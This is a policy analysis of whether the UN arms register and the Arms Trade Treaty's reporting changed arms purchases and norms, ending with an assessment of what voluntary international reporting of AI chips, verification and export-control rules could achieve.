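Few reports to the register cover national production. Wezeman and Wezeman found only four that did among the 70 reports for 2022. For 2018, when fewer states took part, Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, counted nine out of 43. They also report that some governments consider the emphasis on transfers discriminatory, but a proposal to give national production a higher status failed in the 2019 expert group. According to Mensah and Holtom, in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, every expert group has considered the idea, and the only resulting change is a reference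 form that the 2022 group drew up for states that choose to report national production.

Nothing suggests that the register caused any state to build its own weapons. Governments have other motives for doing so, including jobs, exports and the fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. But a fall in imports can't count as restraint until someone has checked whether the country was making more weapons itself.

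### How SIPRI measures the trade

To measure whether the arms trade grew or shrank, researchers have to add up very different weapons. They can't use the register's totals for this, because every warship counts the same in them. SIPRI's trend-indicator value solves this by giving each type of weapon a fixed number of units.

SIPRI bases its values on a core set of weapons whose production costs it knows. It values other weapons by comparing them with that set on features such as weight, speed, range, electronics and year of production. It values a used weapon at 40% of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has significantly refurbished it.

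| Delivery in 2021 | Value of one item (millions of units) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 new Rafale fighters, France to Qatar | 55 | 330 |
| 50 used Centauro armoured vehicles, Italy to Jordan | 0.9 (2.25 if new) | 45 |
| 200 aircraft engines, Russia to China | 3 | 600 |

The engines in the table were for bombers and transport aircraft that China designs and builds itself. They added almost twice as much to SIPRI's total as Qatar's six fighters. Engines fall outside the register's categories, so neither Russia nor China had any reason to report them. SIPRI's measure therefore includes some of what countries need to build aircraft at home, but not the finished aircraft.

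Six Rafales amount to about 1% of a year's world arms trade, which the World Peace Foundation puts at 31,075 million units for 2016. A few deliveries under large contracts can skew the figure for a single year, so SIPRI compares five-year periods, according to the news agency AFP.

SIPRI counts arms deliveries rather than orders, so its data show restraint in purchasing only after a delay. Before the register existed, governments had already ordered many of the fighters and warships delivered in 1993. The register therefore cannot have caused much of the fall in transfers during its first years.

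The register is also one of SIPRI's most frequently used sources. A state that starts reporting may reveal deliveries that SIPRI had missed, so its recorded imports can rise even if it has bought nothing extra. Secrecy lowers recorded imports by hiding deliveries. George and colleagues say that the United States became noticeably more secretive in 2025 about its arms exports to Ukraine, which makes reliable estimates difficult. Both problems make openness look less effective at restraining purchases than it is.

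### Forty years of transfers

The volume of transfers peaked in the mid-1980s, fell to a low in the early 2000s and then rose again.

| Period | Volume of transfers, from SIPRI's data | Reports to the register per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | Highest since 1950 | Register did not exist |
| 1990s | Well below the 1980s | Over 90 in most years |
| Early 2000s | Lowest since the Cold War | About 110–125 |
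| 2015–19 | 20% above 2005–09, and the highest since the Cold War | 43–55 for 2015–18 deliveries |
| 2021–25 | 9.2% above 2016–20 | 41 filed in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 70 in 2023 |

The figures on reporting come from UNODA for the 1990s and from Wezeman and Wezeman for 2021–23. The comparison between 2005–09 and 2015–19 comes from Wezeman and colleagues.

In the table, the arms trade was smallest when the most states reported and grew as fewer did, but changes outside the register explain this pattern much better than reporting does. Most of the lost reports were nil returns, and countries with no arms trade can't have driven a worldwide increase by no longer reporting. The arms trade has also grown since 2021, even though reporting has recovered from its low that year.

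The end of the Cold War explains most of the early fall. The Soviet Union, which had armed its allies on generous terms, dissolved less than three weeks after the Assembly voted for the register. Military budgets also shrank in the 1990s and later recovered. World military spending reached $1,917 billion in 2019, the highest since 1988, and arms imports had grown as well. In Europe, according to Reuters, governments are now rebuilding their armed forces after decades of under-investment. That under-investment kept European imports down. Many of these governments also reported regularly to the UN, but they were saving money because they felt safe.

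Oil prices matter because the Gulf states, which are among the largest arms importers, pay for their weapons largely with income from oil and gas. The fall in crude from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016 would be expected to reduce their orders. But oil prices alone can't explain the recent figures, because Saudi Arabia's imports fell by 31% between 2016–20 and 2021–25 while Qatar's rose by 106% and Kuwait's by 805%, and all three sell into the same world energy market. The timing of each country's orders and deliveries probably mattered more. Kuwait received 51 combat aircraft and 218 tanks in 2021–25 after importing very little in the previous period.

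The war in Ukraine accounts for the latest increase. World transfers rose by 9.2% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, which George and colleagues call the biggest increase since 2011–15. Ukraine's share of imports went from 0.1% to 9.7%. Setting the world total for 2016–20 at 100:

- the total for 2021–25 is 109.2, and Ukraine received 9.7% of that, or 10.6;
- every other country together received 99.9 in the earlier period and 98.6 in the later one.

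Without Ukraine, the world's arms imports would have fallen by about 1%. Other European states also bought more, because they feared Russia and doubted whether the United States would defend its allies. European imports as a whole rose by 210%, and Europe's share of the world total rose from 12% to 33%. Outside Europe, imports fell by about 17%.

The register doesn't deserve credit for that 17%, because much of it reflects production in Chinese and South Korean factories. The register isn't to blame for the overall rise either, because the Assembly had reaffirmed the right of states to arm in self-defence and was hardly trying to keep weapons from a country that has been invaded.

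Rising totals are also weak evidence that the register failed, because it might have slowed the rise. If transfers would otherwise have grown by 11%, growth of 9.2% would be a modest success, but nobody would notice it. If reporting led states that account for a tenth of world imports to buy 10% less than planned, that would be a real achievement, but it would lower the world total by only 1%, much less than the effect of one war.

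### Statistical studies of the arms trade

No published statistical study appears to test whether the register reduced arms purchases. Researchers have carefully modeled who sells weapons to whom, but for other purposes.

*A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (2018) treats the world's arms trade as a network of links between suppliers and customers. It separates the start of a trading relationship from its continuation, and relates both to alliances, types of government, economic size and military spending. Formal alliances make a first transfer more likely and have a smaller effect on later ones. A large economy helps an exporter mostly in winning new customers. A test of the register would have to allow for these factors, since two allies may trade heavily whatever they tell the UN. The model does not include a measure of openness.

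*Censored Regression for Modelling International Small Arms Trading* (2019) covers small arms and ammunition traded among 59 countries, which accounted for 73% to 91% of the recorded volume depending on the year. It models this trade to look for transfers that may have gone unreported. If two countries resemble others that trade heavily but have no recorded trade, the pair should be investigated further. A similar method could help check the register's reports on major weapons, but it would detect hidden trade rather than show whether states had restrained their purchases.

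Research on the Arms Trade Treaty hasn't shown whether states bought or sold fewer arms either. Vestner's *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* examines the treaty's effect on national laws, policies and practice, but explicitly leaves aside states' decisions about particular transfers, so it can't show whether a country with exemplary laws still approves every sale. Vestner found that members generally implement the treaty's prohibitions through their own laws and policies, but that exporters differ widely in how they consider a sale's possible effects on peace and security.

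A study of sales by treaty members would also be difficult because members differ from non-members in much more than their attitude to the treaty. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* reports that eight of the 25 largest exporters of 2020, including the United States and Russia, were non-members, and that these eight made 62% of recorded exports.

### A fair test of the register

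The useful comparison would follow pairs of rival states over time, recording each state's yearly arms orders, from abroad and from its own industry, and whether its rival reported to the UN. Researchers would then compare the change in orders among states whose rival started reporting with the change among similar states whose rival did not. If orders fell from 100 to 90 in the first group and from 100 to 95 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5, the difference between the two changes. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of worldwide trends such as the end of the Cold War.

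Even this design could mislead, because states choose whether to report. Comparing reporters with non-reporters would be much more misleading. Imagine 100 states, 60 in calm regions that each import 10 units of arms a year and 40 in tense regions that each import 30. Reporting does not affect their imports, but 80% of the calm states report and only 25% of the tense ones do.

| | Calm states | Tense states | Average imports |
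|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 48 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Do not report | 12 | 30 | 24.3 |

The reporting states import 45% less, and a careless researcher would credit the register.

Actual reporting is lopsided in a similar way. Wezeman noted in 2003 that many participants were in regions where war between states was very unlikely. Of the 70 states that reported in 2023, 37 were in Europe and two in the Middle East. Democracies were more likely to support conventional arms control, according to a study by Risse summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*. Risse used UN votes from 1994 to 2016 and coded 1,178 resolutions by hand. If democracies are also more likely to report, and less likely to arm against each other, their restraint will look like an effect of reporting.

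The bias can also change direction. Europe has more than half of the reporting states, and its imports recently trebled, while imports fell in the Middle East, where almost no states report. Anyone who carelessly compared reporting and non-reporting states over the past ten years would conclude that reporting makes states buy more.

Following the same states over time accounts for differences that stay constant, such as geography. It doesn't separate the effect of reporting from that of a peace agreement that leads a state to start reporting and its rival to cut orders in the same year. Adjusting for military budgets could hide the effect of reporting on arms purchases, because a government reassured by its rival's reports would probably cut its budget first.

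Changes in reporting that have nothing to do with security would be better evidence, but the few that have occurred are of limited use. The United States missed a deadline because it was short of staff, but its figures arrived only a year late. Ten more countries in the Americas reported after UNODA's recruitment drive, though the region has few arms races that reporting could slow. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty can now have their reports forwarded to the UN, but these mostly repeat what governments had already told the treaty's secretariat.

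UNODA could produce better evidence by choosing at random which states to train first in reporting. Researchers could then see whether those states' neighbours changed their arms orders. This would work only among states that have a rival and would report if someone helped them. Saudi Arabia has been among the world's largest arms importers for years and has never filed a report, but lack of training is unlikely to be the reason.

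## Whether the register changed norms and institutions or remained symbolic

No government seems to have cancelled an arms order because of the register, but its defenders can still argue that it worked, mainly through indirect effects. They say it gave later agreements a list of weapons and a form to copy, and led officials to keep records that parliaments and researchers could use. Critics answer that much of this transparency is symbolic, because states get credit for openness without telling others anything that changes what they think or do.

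### Agreements that borrowed from the register

Holtom and colleagues call the register a "point of reference and inspiration" for exchanges of arms-transfer data in Africa, the Americas and Europe. Holtom had advised four of the register's expert groups by then, so he knew its history well but was hardly neutral. The later agreements clearly borrow from the register. Showing that it caused them would require negotiating records, or testimony that governments would otherwise have agreed on something else or on nothing, and Holtom and colleagues cite neither.

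The closest copy of the register is in Europe, where OSCE members have exchanged annual reports on their arms imports and exports since 1998, using the register's descriptions of the weapons. The register probably influenced what these governments exchanged more than whether they exchanged anything. They were already exchanging data on their armed forces under the Vienna Document, which is older than the register, and they could have designed their own form for reporting arms transfers.

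In the Americas, a voluntary UN request became a regional legal duty. Under the Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, in force since November 2002, parties must report every year on imports and exports in the register's seven categories. The convention goes further than the register by also requiring notice of new weapons within 90 days of their entering a party's forces, including domestically made weapons, which the register treats as optional. However, Colombia had been pressing the UN for openness about arms transfers since 1988, three years before the register existed, so this earlier interest could have produced both the register and the convention.

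The convention did not keep states in its region reporting to the register either. Holtom and colleagues found in 2022 that participation from Latin America and the Caribbean had dropped dramatically, although states there were reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty.

That treaty is the most important of the three, and it draws heavily on the register. When Mensah and Holtom compared the two in 2022, six of the treaty's seven categories of major weapons had the same titles as the register's, and the seventh, combat aircraft, differed only in not naming armed drones. The treaty also makes small arms a full category. Article 13(3) allows a party to send the treaty's secretariat the same information it sends the UN. Under Article 5(3), a party's national definitions of the major weapons may not cover less than the register's descriptions did when the treaty took effect, so definitions that governments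 wrote for a voluntary scheme became a legal minimum. According to Nijs, 70 states had submitted their treaty reports for 2025 by August 2026, and three of them used the register's form.

The register can fairly be credited with the treaty's list of weapons and perhaps its reporting article, but not with its core obligation. Before approving an export, a government must assess whether the weapons could be used in serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse if the risk is overriding. The register never called for any such assessment.

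Even the Arms Trade Treaty's influence is uncertain. The United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) records a press event at which Andrea Varisco discussed recent limits on arms exports. Varisco leads the ATT Monitor, a project of the campaign group Control Arms that audits treaty reports. Spain, for instance, had approved an arms embargo on Israel, and Slovenia had banned the arms trade with it. Varisco said that such decisions fitted the treaty's purpose but that the treaty was not always the main reason for them. The register's influence on these decisions was less direct, so its contribution must be smaller still.

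Because negotiators copied the register's list, the treaty has the same gaps. States need not report larger surface-to-air missiles or weapons that the buying country assembles under licence. Mensah and Holtom note that many states are turning to such licensing arrangements.

### Export records and parliaments

The best evidence that the register helped establish a norm comes from exporters' reporting. According to SIPRI, the 20 largest exporters of 2012–2021 accounted for 98% of the trade. Mensah and Holtom found that all 20 had published export data through the register or the treaty. Thirty years earlier, only a handful of them had published any.

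The comparison doesn't show what changed their minds. Holtom and colleagues say that many of the largest exporters report because national laws or regulations require it. A parliament may have passed such a law to comply with the UN's request, or in response to a scandal at home or to the European Union, whose members must report their arms exports every year. Tracing the origin of each country's law would be the obvious way to find out. France, Italy, Norway and Sweden were early leaders but now publish less detail than they once did, according to the Small Arms Survey, which has scored exporters of small arms on their openness for about 20 years.

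At an Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) meeting in March 2026, Norway and France explained how they report on arms exports to their parliaments, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). The Norwegian government publishes a white paper on arms exports every year. Campaigners and companies comment on it in public hearings, a committee makes recommendations, and the full parliament then debates them, with considerable press coverage. France submits an annual report and has a parliamentary body devoted to export policy.

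Both documents include refused exports, which the UN has never asked states to report to the register. Norwegian and French legislators therefore learn more from their own governments than they could from the UN, and the working group's account does not link either arrangement to the register. The register is more useful where a government tells its parliament nothing. A Kenyan newspaper, for example, learned of 40,000 rifles from Ukraine's report. Such disclosures depend on the foreign supplier reporting honestly, and they do not require the importing government to change its own practice.

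The treaty provides a clearer example than the register of reporting leading a government to improve its procedures. Cameroon led a project, funded by the treaty's trust fund, in which SIPRI helped work out how officials should collect the data. The project produced a public manual in English and French. But a manual is only a step towards keeping working records, and even Paraguay, whose digital systems can follow a weapon from import to final user, still finds it hard to reconcile customs data with what other agencies hold.

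Exporters' and importers' entries do not appear to agree more often than they did in the 1990s, although the available comparisons use different methods. They should agree more often if three decades of filing had made export records much better.

Researchers, including those at SIPRI, have benefited more clearly than parliaments. The ATT Monitor has built a large dataset from treaty reports. But this information is for people outside government, and it affects the arms trade only if someone with power acts on it.

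### Votes for the register and reports to it

In December 2025 the General Assembly again backed the register, reportedly by 150 votes to none with 25 abstentions. By late August 2026, 72 states had reported on their 2025 deliveries, so at least 78 of the 150 states that voted for the register had not.

Of the UN's 193 members, 121 had not reported, and most of those voted for the register. The 25 abstainers could account for at most about a fifth of the non-reporters, and adding the 18 members that did not vote raises this only to 43 of the 121. Some of the abstainers may well be habitual non-reporters. Members of the Arab League, for example, stayed out of the register in the 1990s because it ignored nuclear weapons. But the vote totals don't show who abstained, so checking this would require the roll-call.

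Many states have voted for the register without reporting to it since its early years. The 1991 General Assembly resolution that created it also received 150 votes, but only 82 states had reported by November 1993.

Voting for openness requires nothing more of a government, and voting against it would be embarrassing, so the vote is good evidence that governments think they should be seen to favour reporting but does little to show that they feel bound to report. Those who consider the register symbolic can also point to Qatar, which counted as a participant for 2013 without sending any data.

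Participation is symbolic when a government votes for the register but never files a report. It was more than symbolic for exporters that disclosed deliveries nobody had published before, and for Belarus when it reported armoured vehicles for Sudan, because they gave other governments information, even if no government is known to have acted on it.

### What a legal obligation changed

The register is voluntary, so its supporters might reasonably hope that a treaty would do better. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to report every year by 31 May. The secretariat's figures, which Nijs presented in August 2026, separate reports that arrived by the next treaty conference from later ones.

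| Year of transfers | Reports due | Filed by the next treaty conference | Filed by August 2026 | Share of filed reports closed to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The third-to-last column shows that reporting dropped after the first year and then roughly levelled off, although the second-to-last column makes it look as if reporting is collapsing. ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) says that the reporting rate for 2024 was the lowest yet. But Alexandra Marksteiner, one of the Monitor's researchers, said at the launch that 2024 looked so low partly because states had recently sent in overdue reports for earlier years.

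Much of the fall in reporting since 2015 comes from newer members. By March 2026, ten months after the deadline, 68% of parties had reported on 2024. The rate was 83% among the 61 states that had also owed a report for 2015, according to the working group, which implies about half among the 52 that joined later. Many of those 52 had no established system for controlling arms exports.

The treaty's earliest members have reported fairly consistently for a decade. The register also did well for its first ten years, but the number of reports it received later fell by two-thirds.

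The treaty's legal obligation does seem to produce reports. For 2025, the treaty's reporting rate was 61% and the voluntary register's was 37%. Part of this difference is self-selection, since states that join a treaty with a reporting duty are presumably more willing to report. But 33 states reported on 2018 under the treaty and not to the register. This is better evidence that the obligation matters, because it compares the same governments in the same year.

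Unlike the register, the treaty lets a party close its report so that only other parties can read it. Holtom and colleagues found that 20 of the 64 reports covering 2021 that parties had filed by October 2022 were closed. With late reports included, the closed share for that year is now 34%.

Private reporting removes most of the treaty's advantage over the register for the public. About 49 of the 53 reports due and filed for 2015 were public. About 49 of the 70 for 2025 were also public, but the number of states required to report had almost doubled. Public reports therefore made up 43% of those due for 2025, not far above the register's 37%. *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), from Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats, describes "a consistent trend toward private reporting". The private share did rise up to the reports on 2020, but it has since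 levelled off at around a third.

Open reports can be thin, too. The Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it passes five tests:

- anyone can read it;
- it separates the transfers by type of weapon;
- it names the countries that sold or received them;
- it makes clear whether the figures are for authorised transfers or actual ones;
- it gives either the number of items or their value.

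Of the reports due on 2024, 26 (23%) passed, compared with almost half for 2015. A closed report fails automatically, so the growth of closed reporting accounts for part of the decline. About half of the roughly 53 open reports on 2024 passed. However, Control Arms (2026) told the treaty's August conference that more states than the year before had separated their figures by type of weapon and distinguished authorised from actual transfers.

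Forty-six of the treaty's 118 parties met the deadline for reports on 2025, according to remarks by Marksteiner quoted in Blick's *Inquiète, la Suisse observe l'opacité des ventes d'armes*. That is 40% of the 115 reports due, down from 44% for the previous two years. Diario Libre's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* wrongly stated that only these 46 had reported completely, and named China and Brazil among those that had not. Marksteiner explained that both countries had reported on 2024, but in closed reports, which outsiders can easily mistake for missing ones.

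The treaty's legal obligations are also weakly enforced. By March 2026, 37% of parties had at least one overdue report, and the working group's main response was to recommend that the conference reiterate "its expectation" that they file it. The treaty also requires each new party to describe its national system for controlling arms transfers. Of the 116 states that owed a description, 94 had sent one, but more than half of these are over nine years old, and Nijs counted only eight updates. With so few updates, it would be hard to judge from the descriptions whether the treaty has changed how governments work.

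A treaty binds only the states that join it. The Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons exported and 30,000 imported in public reports for 2024. Marksteiner attributed the gap to large importers that have never joined the treaty.

### Why reports are missing or closed

Diplomats most often cite a lack of staff as the reason for missing reports, and the treaty's figures partly support this explanation. Between March and August 2026 the secretariat received 11 overdue reports, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles. These small states had little to hide, and they seem to have cleared a backlog once someone had time. The same explanation fits many newer parties. It cannot explain why some states keep their reports closed, because a closed report takes as much work to compile as an open one.

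Duplicate reporting was once a plausible excuse for staying out of the register, but it is weaker now that parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can have their treaty reports forwarded to the UN. Parties allowed this for 41 of the 70 reports on 2025. About 49 of the 70 were public, so few states that were willing to publish their figures declined, and some of those may have reported to the UN separately. Most of the other 29 reports were confidential. For the states that reported confidentially, the obstacle is publication, because the register makes everything public. The roughly 75 UN members outside the treaty never had the excuse of duplicate reporting, because they have no treaty report to write.

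The share of closed reports rose every year from the reports on 2015 to those on 2020, which were due in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The rise came too early for secrecy about arming Ukraine to explain it, and the share has fallen slightly since. The war may have made governments vaguer about particular deliveries, but they were already in the habit of closing reports. Some of the increase may reflect which states joined. China, for instance, became a party in 2020.

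Weak interest is harder to measure, but the working group's meeting in March 2026 gives a fair idea of it. Delegates expressed concern about low reporting, but when the chair asked what they were doing about it or for new proposals, nobody offered a specific initiative. Nobody suggested a topic for the following year's work either. Of the 118 parties, 20 had replied to the secretariat's survey about its reporting tools. Governments had never used an online platform meant for exchanging information with each other for that purpose, and respondents thought this was mostly because states did not know what it was for.

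This is about the closest the record comes to showing that the register's transparency was symbolic. Governments that relied on each other's reports would presumably have complained in detail about the missing ones, or at least answered the survey.

Closed reports, by contrast, suggest that governments do not report only to get credit for openness, since a bland public report would be enough for that. A government that closes its report gives up the public credit but still lets more than 100 other states read the figures, so it evidently thinks the contents would matter to somebody. A closed report could even be franker than an open one, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is, and neither can a rival that has not joined the treaty. India, for example, is not a party, so it would have to rely on whatever China sends the register.

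Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Training helps a government that lacks staff, but it won't persuade one that prefers secrecy. *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Union called for political outreach alongside technical help at the August conference. The EU also suggested that groups of states in a region report at the same time to build confidence. A government that is afraid of being the only one to show its purchases would then have less reason to hold back. But the arrangement would work only if its neighbours took part too, which is hard to achieve for the neighbours of Saudi Arabia or India.

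## What voluntary reporting of AI hardware could be expected to achieve

A voluntary register of AI chips would probably improve public knowledge of how much computing power each country has, and it might expose a few large omissions. It is unlikely to make the United States and China much less afraid of each other, and even less likely to lead anyone to buy fewer chips.

### Proposals and rules so far

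Early proposals for confidence-building in AI included little about hardware. In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on voluntary measures, mainly hotlines, incident reports and published descriptions of AI models. The same year Mauricio Baker, who had studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties, examined how states could account for their specialised chips if they let inspectors in.

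Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also assumed that rivals would want checks. In one of their methods, a government reports its own chips, inspectors count them, and security cameras or tamper-resistant electronics confirm that they stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly train one model across several sites.

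A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people, and they admit that the political will for this does not yet exist. Like most researchers, they measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. The treaty would require any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a declared facility.

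Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would give an international body a register of these groups. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, governments would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

The United States and China have agreed to something much vaguer. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American agenda is to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep people in control and have the two countries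 warn each other of serious incidents.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without details. None of these accounts mentions a count of chips.

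Compulsory reporting is advancing faster, mainly because of American export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the American export control agency, BIS, issued a rule to close this gap (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

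The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia is preparing its own law, which would require data centres to disclose their operators, locations and numbers of chips, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

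| Scheme | Status | Who reports to whom | What they report | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | Voluntary, set up in 1991 | States to the UN | Last year's deliveries of major weapons | None |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposed in 2025 | States to an international body | Location, type, number and serial numbers of chips | Inspections |
| US rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | American companies receiving chips in five countries to the US government | Monthly reports | Companies that don't report lose their exemption |
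| Malaysian law | Bill expected in 2027 | Data centres to their own government | Operators, locations, electricity use, some imported chips | Not announced |

### How AI chips differ from weapons

AI chips should be easier to count than weapons in some respects. A few companies design nearly all the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, usually in huge buildings that use as much electricity as a town and are far harder to hide than 20 tanks in a forest.

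A tank normally belongs to an army and stays useful for decades, while a chip usually belongs to a company. The company can rent the chip to a customer on another continent, or switch it overnight from answering students' questions to training a new model. A neighbour can therefore learn more about a country's military plans from the number of its tanks than from the number of its chips.

### Who would report

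The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter. A single report from the US government could therefore cover most of the world's AI chips, if it counted them by owner. Scher and Thiergart also argue that concentrated computing power reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

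This concentration also makes a voluntary scheme fragile. When the United States failed to report to the UN register, the register could miss 42% of the world's arms exports. A chip register could miss more than 70% of the world's computing power without US participation.

Governments also know less about chips than about their own tanks. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with clients, and that companies that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips. A government cannot report information it does not have, so voluntary reporting between states would depend on each government requiring companies to report to it. Paul Triolo, a specialist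 on Chinese technology policy, made the same point about the planned incident channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Taiwan makes most AI chips but could not report to a UN register, which would be a problem from the start. China once left the arms register because the United States listed deliveries to Taiwan, and it might object to any reporting form that treated Taiwan as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement that includes the United States, though it has not joined the nuclear treaty itself.

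China would have an even stronger reason to stay out. Many of its chips arrived in breach of American law, so a full report would help American investigators find the smugglers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American rule on rented chips, and they would probably see a register as another way to enforce it. The United States may also be reluctant. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

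A respectable number of countries would probably report, because those that want American chips would like to seem trustworthy, and those with no chips could easily say so. China would probably send nothing, or only a national total. This expectation would be wrong if China declared its chips by model, including imports, within the first two annual rounds.

### How well outsiders could check the reports

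Trade statistics already allow the kind of comparison the UN register relies on. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz finds that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia's show $0.6 billion of exports to China, about 16% as much.

Epoch AI treats the gap as consistent with smuggling, but it could have other causes. Malaysia may, for example, list Hong Kong as the destination of goods that China later records as Malaysian. The comparison is still encouraging for a register, because China recorded more as the importer, whereas importers in the arms trade are usually the ones that don't report. This may be because buying the servers broke American law but not Chinese law. Customs officials also collect these figures whether or not their government has joined a transparency scheme.

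Independent trackers could help, as SIPRI does for weapons. For two companion articles, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power separately and compared their results only at the end. One added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western chips, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need, and reached about 2.8 million. The second writer cautioned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

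Trackers still make large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. That error equals more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Trackers are therefore better at checking the total for a country as large as the United States than at finding what a smaller owner has hidden.

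Large data centres are hard to conceal entirely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where they are, but expect more trouble with small ones. Seeing a building does not reveal how many chips are in it, however. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an argument by the website Tom's Hardware that working out the number from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". If each chip needs between 1 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that uses 100 megawatts could be running anything from 50,000 to 100,000 chips, and it might have thousands more switched off.

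Outsiders could probably catch a government that left out one of its largest data centres, but not one that left out a tenth of its chips. They would probably match fewer than half of individual deliveries, as in the arms trade. Inspectors could test this in one willing country by counting its chips and comparing the total with the outsiders' estimate. An estimate within 10% of the count would show that reports are easier to check than expected.

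### What would be left out

Smuggled chips would be the largest known gap in voluntary reporting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI says this is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied roughly 1.2 million.

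If China declared all of those 1.2 million and none of the smuggled chips, its report would cover

- 81% of its computing power at the low estimate of smuggling;
- 65% at the median;
- 43% at the high estimate.

Other investigations find less, mostly because they look at narrower evidence. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in 2023–2025. That is less than 1% of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

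Reports on rented chips would be harder to interpret, because they could all be accurate without showing who uses the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If so, Malaysia could correctly list the chips as imports while a Chinese company was using them. Speedmatrix's Singaporean owner, Megaspeed, says it takes its obligations under American export controls extremely seriously. Malaysian agencies were still looking into the matter in November 2026.

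In another case, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech had been using about 2,300 leading chips remotely (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That is roughly three times the new American threshold, even if each chip was only as powerful as an H100. Such arrangements were often legal until November 2026. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller shipped nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

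A register of imports would also miss the chips that China makes itself. For now this gap may be small. David Feith, who has testified in favour of export controls, cites an estimate that puts the Chinese company Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing capacity at only 1–2% of American output. But the gap would favour China by hiding more of its capacity than of America's, because most American chips are made in Taiwan and would count as imports. The gap would also grow if export controls pushed China to make more of its own chips.

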